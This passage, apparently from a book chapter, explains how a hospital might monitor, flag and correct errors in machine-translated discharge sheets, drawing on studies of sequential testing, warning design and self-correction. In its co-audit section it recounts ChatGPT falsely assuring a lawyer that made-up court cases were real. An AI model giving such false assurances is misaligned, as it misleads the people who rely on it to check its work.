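This reduces the variance to 0.0196 − 0.0147² / 0.0608 = 0.016, and the margin to about 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues make the weight slightly smaller when there are few unlabelled cases, but with 9,600 of them the difference is negligible.

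The detector saves a modest amount of work, about 22 hours, because without the flags the nurse would have to label about 490 sheets instead of 400 to get the same margin. A better detector would save more. If its specificity were 99% and its sensitivity stayed the same, the margin would fall to about 1 point.

Prediction-powered inference also works with the new sheet layout that made the flag-rate correction inaccurate. When specificity falls to 93%, the flag rate rises in both the sample and the whole month. On average the two increases cancel out, so the estimate stays centred on 2%. This requires a random sample from the same month. If the nurse labelled only Spanish sheets, or sheets from before the change, the estimate could be wrong.

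### Checking every week

So far, the hospital has calculated its error rate once. Monitoring repeats the calculation, and each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the hospital applies it to a fresh batch every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. With weekly batches, it is 93%. D3M has the same problem because its false-alarm rate is set for a single batch.

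Adding new labels to the old ones before each look doesn't remove the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of data with a known average and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound as the data came in. At any single moment chosen in advance, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. But when they looked repeatedly, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

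One remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among all the tests, so that each of 52 weekly tests gets about 0.1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections delay detection of real harm because they don't account for how much successive tests have in common.

A sequential test instead keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often the auditor looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its error rate exceeds 1%. It starts with an imaginary $1, and a nurse checks random sheets one at a time. A harmful error doubles the money, and a sound sheet reduces it by about 1%. If the error rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair:

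0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 1

In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. The hospital can therefore check the money after every sheet and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. At an error rate of 2%, the alarm would take roughly 800 sheets on average, or 200 hours of the nurse's time. At 4%, it would take about 180 sheets.

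Podkopaev and Ramdas use more flexible methods, which don't fix the bet for one particular error rate. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Use labelled cases from before release to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate.
2. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound on the current error rate that stays valid however often the auditor looks.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

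The test requires labels, although they can arrive late or cover only some cases. It also requires a good measurement of the original error rate. With ten errors in the 500 sheets checked before launch, an upper bound on the original rate is about 3.4%. If the tolerance is one percentage point, the hospital would have to be confident that the current rate was above 4.4% before raising an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, which avoids this problem, and the hospital's 1% constraint is already such a limit.

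When the error rate varies, their test tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors can hide a later increase. Suppose the service has an error rate of 2% for 12 months and then 4%. One month after the change, the average is still only 2.2%, and it takes 12 months to reach 3%. The imaginary money has a similar weakness, because a long run of sound sheets leaves the hospital with so little that it takes many errors to build the money back up.

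An auditor can deal with this by starting a new test at every look and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This method will eventually raise a false alarm. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising one, Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the first will come after at least 100 looks on average, or nearly two years of weekly looks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for detecting when a change happens, and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in errors is larger.

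Zhang and colleagues combined sequential testing with prediction-powered inference. In one experiment, they monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with a human label and 15 with answers from a second model. They added harder questions from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm around step 500, and a test that used only the human labels did so around step 530.

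The second model therefore saved about 30 human labels. A stronger model saved more. When GPT-4.1 supplied the answers, the alarm came at step 461 on average, or at step 450 with a tuned weight. Even then, the monitor took 170 steps to detect a decline that had already passed the limit. Most of the experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital. Allowing a lower chance would have delayed the alarms.

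Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard in digital health. For the translation service, this would mean choosing the limit, the weekly sample and the permitted false-alarm rate before the first sheet goes out.

### When users notice first

Large AI companies can also miss a decline. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three faults that had degraded its Claude models' answers. Users had noticed the decline, but the company's evaluations had not detected it.

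A fixed set of test questions can miss such a fault if it affects only some requests. If a faulty server handles 1% of requests, a daily test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of not reaching it on a given day, and a question that does reach it might still get a good answer. A test that runs on separate machines will never reach the faulty server. The hospital should therefore sample the sheets that patients actually received, instead of sending the same test sheets through the program every week.

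The hospital can use complaints to choose extra sheets to check. If several pharmacists call about odd doses in one week, a nurse can check more sheets from that week. The hospital should keep these sheets out of the random sample, because sheets chosen after complaints would make the error rate look higher than it is.

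## Warning users when they read an output

A flag protects a patient only if somebody acts on it. When the hospital's number check finds 25 mg in the Spanish sheet and 2.5 mg in the English one, the nurse at the discharge desk might see a red banner, a percentage, or the two doses side by side. Experiments with users show that the choice of display matters and that some popular designs hardly help.

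### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. A good warning reduces over-reliance without adding much under-reliance, so the hospital has to measure both.

Suppose that without warnings, staff hand out every sheet, including the 200 harmful ones. One warning leads them to hold back 120 harmful sheets and 200 sound ones, while another leads them to hold back the same 120 harmful sheets but 3,000 sound ones. Both warnings reduce over-reliance from 100% to 40% of the harmful sheets. Under-reliance rises to 2% of the sound sheets with the first warning and to 31% with the second, which mostly makes staff suspicious of every sheet.

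Overall accuracy would hide all this, because handing out every sheet is the right decision 98% of the time. Researchers usually avoid the problem by showing participants about as many wrong outputs as correct ones. But participants soon learn to expect errors, unlike a nurse who sees one harmful sheet in 50, so the over-reliance rates measured in these studies may not apply in a hospital.

The designer of a warning has four main choices:

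| Choice | Options | On the warfarin sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs carry a warning | All, or only flagged ones | A notice on 10,000 sheets a month, or on about 650 |
| What the warning marks | The whole output, or the doubtful words | A banner across the page, or shading on "25 mg" |
| What it contains | A score, a reason, or a means of checking | "Confidence: 62%", "The dose has changed", or both doses side by side |
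| What the reader must do | Nothing, or confirm | The nurse can print the sheet at once, or must enter the dose first |

### Scores and back-translations for physicians

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied a task very close to the hospital's. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first did this without help. Then 30 judged the same sentences with a label from a quality estimation model, and the other 35 with a back-translation. Bilingual physicians had already found 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had graded the clinical risk of each.

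The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A correct decision adds the confidence rating divided by 5, and a wrong decision subtracts the same amount, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. With quality estimation, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale from −100 to 100. With back-translation, it hardly changed, from 7.9 to 8.6.

The ranking reversed for dangerous errors. The table gives the share of physicians who correctly withheld five of the inadequate translations.

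| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

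The wording of the quality labels probably explains much of the gap. Each translation was labeled as consistent with the source, retaining most of its meaning, or preserving only some of it. Both high-risk translations received the middle label. A physician can't tell from "most of the meaning" whether the missing part is a polite phrase or the dose of an antibiotic. The epilepsy sentence received the lowest label, and 80% of the physicians withheld it. Of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, five had the middle label and two had the best one.

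A back-translation shows the physician what has changed, but it can make an adequate translation look bad. The physicians who had quality labels did better on the adequate translations. Back-translation therefore seems to have been better at preventing over-reliance, and quality labels at preventing under-reliance. Neither helped much with the ibuprofen sentence, whose back-translation must have looked acceptable to most of the physicians who saw it.

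The physicians' preferences were a poor guide to what protected patients. On average, the quality estimation group rated how confident they would be using the tool in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the back-translation group. When Mehandru and colleagues asked what feedback they would want most, physicians chose a plain indicator of whether the translation is correct, an explanation of where the errors are, and categories of error that matter in medicine.

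### Feedback for people who cannot read the translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of feedback. Their 73 participants were English speakers with little or no Spanish, who had to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Of the 20 translations, ten were safe and ten needed review by a bilingual person. Each participant judged every translation twice, first without help and then with one of these:

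- error highlights, which colour the suspect Spanish words by severity
- an explanation, in which a language model assesses the translation in one or two sentences
- a back-translation into English
- a question table, which lists questions about the English text and gives two answers to each, one from the original and one from the back-translation, in blue if they differ

For the warfarin sheet, a question table might list "How much warfarin should the patient take?" and show the answer "2.5 mg" from the original next to "25 mg" from the back-translation. The reader doesn't have to search two full texts for the difference.

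| Feedback | Correct final decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 65% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 69% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 77% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Ki and colleagues call the last two columns over-reliance and under-reliance, meaning reliance on the feedback, not the translation. Someone who rejects a good translation because of a false alarm has over-relied on the feedback, though they trusted the translation too little.

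The highlights were the only type of feedback that did not significantly improve decisions. They marked words in a language the participants couldn't read, and participants found them the most tiring to use. Participants rated the explanations as helpful as the back-translations, but the explanations led the most people to change a right decision to a wrong one. The explanations gave fluent verdicts that were easy to accept and that these participants couldn't check. With a back-translation or a question table, they could compare two English texts.

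Back-translation improved overall results here but not among the physicians, and one likely reason is that the two studies used different kinds of errors. Ki and colleagues used translations with planted errors, so a difference in the back-translation usually pointed to a planted error. Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate's output on sentences chosen partly for their complexity, and translating that output back could easily add new oddities.

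Even with the question table, nearly a quarter of the final decisions were wrong. In most groups, participants were better at recognising safe translations than unsafe ones, although catching the unsafe ones matters more in a hospital.

These results apply to the English-speaking nurse, not to the patient, who reads Spanish and can't check the translation against an English back-translation. Ki and colleagues note that feedback for such readers would need a different design and its own study. Until someone tests such a design, a Spanish-speaking pharmacist's phone number may be the most useful thing to print on the patient's sheet.

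### Confidence as a number or a phrase

Many designers would start with a confidence score, because it is short and works for any output. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question was about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Some participants saw no indicator, and others saw sources or a confidence rating, either in words, such as "high" or "low", or as a percentage, such as 85% or 30%.

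People who saw a confidence rating gave high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference was only 0.15 points, and people still considered the low-confidence answers more accurate than not. The experiment measured impressions, since nobody had to decide whether to take a dose, but such a small effect suggests that a low score alone would stop few people from relying on a wrong sheet.

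Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason. Some took "85% confidence" to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer matched its source to that degree. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several users switched between meanings during their interviews.

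Even a calibrated score that users understand does not show them which of several outputs with similar scores are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's accuracy but, for this reason, did not improve their decisions.

Warnings in words can work better than numbers, but small changes in wording matter. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. When the system's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less often and gave more accurate answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues attribute the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a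 weaker effect that was not statistically significant, so the experiment leaves open whether they work.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be.

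Expressions of doubt help users only if the system uses them mainly when it is wrong. They don't warn users about errors the system makes with confidence, such as the lost decimal point.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

Experiments have been less encouraging than one might expect about marking a detail such as "25 mg" instead of scoring the whole sheet. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links supplied with the answer or search the web before deciding.

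One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw each word shaded in red according to the model's uncertainty about it. The table gives estimates from the paper's statistical models.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
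|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the formats significantly changed accuracy. Word shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73% overall, with no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Participants who saw the diagram clicked on supplied links about 32 times per 100 questions and searched the web about 25 times, compared with about 56 and 34 times in the group that saw no uncertainty information. They seem to have studied the diagram instead of checking the facts elsewhere.

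The quality of the scores may explain this result. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident when wrong, and they did not select answers for which the scores worked well. Readers could think that a wrong answer with little red on it had passed a check. The researchers also used a different method to estimate uncertainty for each format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scores.

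One experiment shows how much the detector matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct faulty code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer did three tasks and had up to ten minutes for each. In one task, the code had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and in the third, they marked tokens that programmers were likely to change.

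| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to be changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

The highlights looked the same in both cases, but people worked faster with those that predicted changes than with those that marked low-probability text. The differences in passed tests were not statistically significant. Low probability was a poor guide because a model may assign a low probability to a function's name when any name would work.

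Vasconcelos and colleagues built the better highlights by having other programmers correct the same code beforehand and recording what they changed. No operator has such corrections for new outputs, so the result is closer to an upper limit on how much highlighting can help. For the hospital, the result supports marking a word only when a precise check has found a specific fault, such as a number missing from the English.

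### Standing disclaimers and unmarked outputs

The simplest warning is a standing disclaimer, a fixed notice on every output that the system can make mistakes. It takes almost no effort to add, and every wrong output carries it. But because the notice is the same on every sheet, it can't help a nurse tell the 200 harmful sheets from the other 9,800. If it led staff to query one sheet in ten at random, they would query about 20 harmful sheets and 980 sound ones.

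A disclaimer can still help by making people check the output, if they have the means to. *PaperTrail* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. Marking uncertain words also reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed users down and did not reliably help them accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, even participants who saw no uncertainty information often checked the answers, and many explained that they knew AI systems make mistakes.

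Warning only on flagged outputs also risks readers taking the absence of a warning as approval. When the detector in Ki and colleagues' experiment found nothing, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors", which is easy to read as "there are no errors". The programmers with the better highlights also left more of the unmarked code alone. In one task, correcting only the highlighted tokens produced code that passed the supplied tests but failed in a rare case. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights made that mistake. This was no more common than in the other groups, but they submitted their code sooner.

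At the hospital, 40 harmful sheets a month are not flagged. A short standing notice of what the checks cover, such as "Automatic checks compared numbers and drug names only", would make an unflagged sheet look less like an approved one.

### Co-audit tools

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a notice asking people to check AI output is not enough, because checking is hard and gets harder as outputs grow more complex. The paper uses the term co-audit for any tool that helps a person check a particular output. In the paper's account, a user writes a prompt, audits the response, and then accepts it, repairs it or tries again. The tool supports the audit step and need not use AI itself.

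Their main examples are for spreadsheets. With one tool, a user asks for a calculation in plain English, and a language model writes the code. The tool then translates the code into numbered steps in plain English, such as "Column sales divided by 12", so that someone who can't read code can see what the program will do and edit the steps. Another tool, ColDeco, splits a complicated calculation into helper columns and groups the rows that the program handled the same way. If a program builds initials from first, middle and last names and fails for some people, those people form a separate group. The user can find the fault by inspecting one row from each group instead of every row.

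A co-audit screen could also help at the discharge desk by listing each drug's dose in the English sheet, the Spanish sheet and the pharmacy's records, with each dose linked to the line it came from. A nurse could compare the doses in perhaps a minute without knowing Spanish, and would also catch a wrong dose that was already in the English sheet.

Gordon and colleagues collected ten design principles at a workshop of Microsoft employees. One is to direct the user's attention to the most likely error. Another is not to rely on a language model alone to check itself. They illustrate this with a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT said they were, the lawyer submitted them, and a judge fined him.

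The principles are informed opinion, not experimental results. Gordon and colleagues also expect people to trust some co-audit tools too much and ignore others that take too much effort. Ki and colleagues' question table is a form of co-audit, and its results are the best evidence here that co-audit can work.

### Alarm fatigue and confirmation

People who receive many false or irrelevant alarms start to dismiss even the real ones. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospitals have long seen it with programs that warn doctors about drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

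Overriding an alert is often the right decision, for example when a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years. But clinicians who get used to overriding alerts can start to override ones that matter. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit, and accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

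The share of harmful sheets that the hospital's staff stop is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of correct flags they act on. The detector with 80% sensitivity raises 650 flags a month, of which 490 are false. If the nurses tire of the false flags and ignore half of all flags, they stop 80 harmful sheets instead of 160. A stricter threshold with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises only 218 flags, of which 98 are false. If the nurses act on 95% of those, they stop 114 harmful sheets, so the stricter threshold would protect more patients even though it detects fewer errors.

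The hospital can also interrupt nurses less often by grouping several faults on a sheet into one warning. If the number check repeatedly flags "2,5", an engineer should fix the rule so that nurses don't have to dismiss the same false alarm every day.

Requiring confirmation makes a warning harder to ignore. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in *To trust or to think* (2021) that interfaces that make people think before accepting AI advice can reduce over-reliance. A nurse can click a button without reading, so a better version would ask the nurse to type the dose from each sheet and release the sheet only if the typed dose matches the one on it. At one minute each, this would take about 11 hours a month for 650 flags, but 167 hours for all 10,000 sheets. The hospital should therefore require typing only for possible critical errors and add only a note for possible minor ones.

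### Who is responsible after a warning

Critics can object that a warning protects the operator more than the user. If a patient takes 25 mg of warfarin as directed by a sheet with "may contain errors" at the bottom, the hospital can point to the notice, but the patient had no way to find the error. Gordon and colleagues also expect that AI systems and checking tools may confuse people about who is responsible for a harmful mistake.

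One reply to this objection is that people can judge more than they seem able to if they get suitable help. With a back-translation, 94% of physicians who knew no Chinese rejected the faulty antibiotic instructions. But this reply covers only warnings that come with a way to check the output. Even then it is only a partial answer, because people using the best aid in Ki and colleagues' experiment still got nearly a quarter of decisions wrong.

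A vague warning may be better than none, because a patient who knows that a machine translated the sheet can call and ask about it. But the warning may also lead a patient to distrust the whole sheet and stop taking a drug that it describes correctly. For someone on a blood thinner, stopping can lead to a clot.

The objection is strongest when a warning replaces work the operator could have done. The hospital has the English text, the prescription and access to interpreters, and the patient has none of these. So the hospital should resolve a suspected wrong dose before the patient receives the sheet, and send the warning to a staff member with the authority to withhold the sheet. The hospital can also notify the patient, but only in addition to these steps.

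### A vague warning and a usable one

Both of these warnings could appear on the nurse's screen when the Spanish sheet gives 25 mg of warfarin. The first is vague:

> AI translation. Confidence: 85%. This text may contain errors. Please check it before use.

The second is usable:

> Do not hand out this sheet yet. The warfarin doses do not match.
>
> English, line 4: 2.5 mg once a day
>
> Spanish, line 4: 25 mg once a day
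>
> Compare both with the prescription, then call an interpreter to correct the sheet. This check covers numbers only.

The first warning would apply to almost any of the 10,000 sheets. A nurse could read the 85% in several ways, including as a sign that the sheet is probably fine. A nurse who doesn't know Spanish also can't check the Spanish text.

The second identifies the fault and shows the evidence in figures that the nurse can read in either language. This also lets the nurse dismiss a false alarm quickly. If the program had misread "2,5" as "25", the nurse could see the error by checking line 4, and would have less reason to start ignoring flags. The last sentence makes the nurse less likely to correct the dose and assume that the rest of the sheet is correct.

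The hospital should still test the second warning on its own staff, using some sheets with planted errors and some correct sheets with false flags. The sheets with errors would measure over-reliance, and the falsely flagged sheets would show how often the warning makes staff hold back a correct sheet.

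## Correcting delivered outputs and repairing the system

A nurse who finds a wrong dose on a translated sheet still in the printer tray can have it corrected within minutes. If the patient has already taken the sheet home, the hospital has to find the patient, every copy of the sheet and anyone else who relied on it. Either way, the hospital then has to keep the translation service from repeating the mistake.

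### Before delivery

An operator who catches an error in time can withhold the output, run the system again, have a program edit the faulty words, or pass the case to a person. If the operator withholds the Spanish warfarin sheet, the patient may guess at what the English one says. Running the translation again helps only if the mistake varies between runs. An automatic edit is quick but can introduce a new error. An interpreter is the most reliable option, but the patient may have to wait for one.

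Whether a program or a person handles an error should depend on how much the check reveals about it. If the English version of a sheet has 2.5 mg and the Spanish has 25 mg, a program can copy the English number into the Spanish and run all the checks again. If a judge model has only given the sheet a low score, the program has nothing specific to edit, and a person should read the sheet.

An operator can also step in before an error occurs. Alamdari and colleagues added a predictor to their monitor that estimates how likely an AI agent is to break a rule later. When the risk is high, the program changes the agent's input or replaces its output. In their experiments, this significantly reduced violations and largely preserved the agents' task performance.

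### Corrections that spoil sound outputs

The simplest automatic correction is to ask the model to reconsider its answer, but this can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured this effect in 29 open-weight models. The models answered questions about short texts, school arithmetic, and cause and correlation, then revised their answers without new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

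Zhang uses two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If *A* is the accuracy before revision:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

For the translation service, *A* is 98%, so revising every sheet helps only if the harm rate is less than 1/49 of the recovery rate. The table applies published rates to the hospital's 10,000 sheets and to the 650 that its detector flags. The last row comes from *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with RARR, a method that looks up evidence before revising.

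| Source of the rates | Recovery rate | Harm rate | All sheets: repaired / spoiled | Flagged sheets: repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, questions about texts | 20.7% | 1.4% | 41 / 140 | 33 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 48.1% | 4.2% | 96 / 411 | 77 / 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 35.0% | 19.1% | 70 / 1,875 | 56 / 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with RARR, three hard tasks | 47.1% | 4.5% | 94 / 441 | 75 / 22 |

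Revising every sheet would do more harm than good under all four sets of rates. Revising only the flagged sheets would help under three of the four, because about a quarter of those sheets are wrong. These rates come from questions with short answers, so the hospital would have to measure its own. A spoiled translation might also be clumsy rather than dangerous.

Llama's accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 17% to 43%, but it also spoiled 19% of the answers it had right at first, which the accuracy figures alone don't show. The 17% starting figure is suspiciously low, since this model normally solves most such problems. Zhang counted missing answers as wrong, so part of the gain may come from answers that the program couldn't read the first time.

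The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five instructions on the questions about texts, and accuracy fell on average with each of them. It fell least with a neutral instruction, while more forceful requests to change the answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. On the questions about texts, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 72%, but revising selectively raised it to 86%. On the questions about causes, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but using the classifier eliminated this gain. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on separate data.

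*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports more favourable results, with self-correction raising accuracy on all its benchmarks when data from the models were pooled. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases on logic puzzles with easily verified solutions, but in up to 13.25% on two collections of very hard questions. Models seem to introduce fewer errors when they can check the revised answer.

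Correcting translations is harder than these figures suggest. The translation competition WMT25 (2025) included a task in which programs received a translation with its suspected errors marked and had to correct it with as few changes as possible. Only two of the six entries raised the average quality score, which a program calculated, and the other four lowered it. The best entry gained 0.02 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1 by having another model translate the passage again.

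*Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on professional corrections of English–Sinhala translations. On literary texts, all three made the translations worse. With the smallest Gemma model, the number of edits needed to reach the professional version rose from 25.0 to 25.9 per 100 words. The researchers then made the program favour the original wording and tested whether the model's confidence could show which edits to allow. The more the program relied on confidence, the worse the result. The version that ignored confidence did best, but it only matched the unedited translations.

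About half of the professional corrections in the literary sample were purely stylistic, so these figures don't measure dangerous errors. But they suggest that if one dose on a sheet is wrong, a hospital shouldn't let a model edit the whole sheet. The models' edits did improve much poorer translations, because those had more errors to fix and less good text to damage.

### Correcting errors during reasoning

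Correction can also start before the model has finished its answer. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, published in November, check a model's mathematics while it is still writing:

1. A program reads the text as it appears and picks out completed equations. It skips definitions and most equations that the model still has to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0.
2. A computer algebra system calculates both sides, using sample values for any variables.
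3. If the sides differ, the program stops the model and deletes everything after the faulty line. It then adds a short note that the line is wrong, with the two values where it has them.
4. The model continues from the note. The program does this at most three times per question.

The program doesn't supply the right step, so the model still has to find it. The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each.

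| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers with at least one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The answers became 6% to 7% longer, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. All the improvement came from answers in which the program found a faulty line. Depending on the model, it found one in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without checks, and 21% to 51% of those ended up right when the program intervened.

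Elimelech and colleagues don't report how many right answers the corrections made wrong, although the overall effect was positive for every model. The program certainly interrupted some reasoning that would have reached the right answer. Without corrections, at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers contained a line that the program would have flagged, but only 38% were wrong, so at least 15% contained such a line and were still right. In some of these, the model may have corrected its own mistake. In others, the program may have flagged a correct equation, because some equations hold only under assumptions stated elsewhere in the problem.

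The method detects local calculation errors, such as a wrong sign, but it can't detect when a model has misread the problem or chosen the wrong approach.

### Tracing 60 patients

Suppose the translation vendor releases an update on 1 March, and the new version sometimes leaves the English word "once" on the dosing line, where a Spanish reader may take it to mean eleven. On 12 April, a pharmacist calls because a patient has asked whether he should really take a tablet eleven times a day. None of the hospital's checks had raised a flag. The hospital now has to find everyone with the same fault on their sheet:

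1. A nurse compares the patient's sheet with the English original and the prescription, and confirms the error.
2. An engineer searches the log for every Spanish sheet since 1 March with "once" on a dosing line, except in clock times. The search finds 64 among about 12,600 Spanish sheets.
3. The nurse reads all 64 in 16 hours. Four correctly tell the patient to take a drug for eleven days, which leaves 60 wrong sheets.
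4. The engineer runs the same search on February's sheets and finds no errors, which points to the update as the cause.
5. The engineer looks for related faults, such as other English words left in Spanish sheets, and checks the Haitian Creole sheets that the new version translated.

The patient has a paper copy of each wrong sheet, and there may be others on the patient website, at the pharmacy and in the family doctor's records. The hospital should replace the electronic copies and mark the old ones as withdrawn, but keep one old copy in its own log as evidence.

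It also has to find out who acted on the sheet. A visiting nurse may have filled a pill box from it, or an emergency doctor may be treating a patient's bleeding without knowing the cause. The order of the calls should depend on the drug. Patients on warfarin or insulin need a call the same day, but those using a skin cream can wait until the next.

The hospital can trace 45 of the 60 patients. Seventeen of the sheets are more than 30 days old, and the hospital has deleted the names from their log entries to protect privacy. Staff identify eight of these patients by matching the drug, dose and discharge date with the pharmacy's records, but they can't identify the other nine. Another six patients have outdated phone numbers and addresses.

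| Stage | Patients | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Received a wrong sheet | 60 | 100% |
| Traceable | 45 | 75% |
| Reached by phone or visit | 41 | 68% |
| Could repeat the correct instruction | 38 | 63% |

The hospital should report all four figures, because saying only that it had written to every patient it could trace would sound like complete success when 22 of the 60 might still be following the wrong instruction. It should also keep the case open for the patients it hasn't reached.

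For the 15 it can't trace, the hospital could write to everyone who has received a Spanish sheet since 1 March and whose address it still has. But more than 99% of those patients received sheets without this error, and a vague letter might lead some to stop a drug they need. A better letter would ask them to look for the word "once" next to a dose, which they can do because they read Spanish. The hospital could also post this request at local pharmacies and clinics, and ask nearby emergency departments to look out for overdoses.

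### The correction notice

A notice that says only "your discharge sheet may contain an error" would leave patients to guess what to do. It should contain:

- the date of the sheet and the drug concerned
- the wrong instruction and the correct one
- what the patient should do now, and what not to stop doing
- the symptoms that need urgent care
- a phone number where someone speaks the patient's language
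- what went wrong, and what the hospital doesn't know yet

For a patient on warfarin, it might read like this in English:

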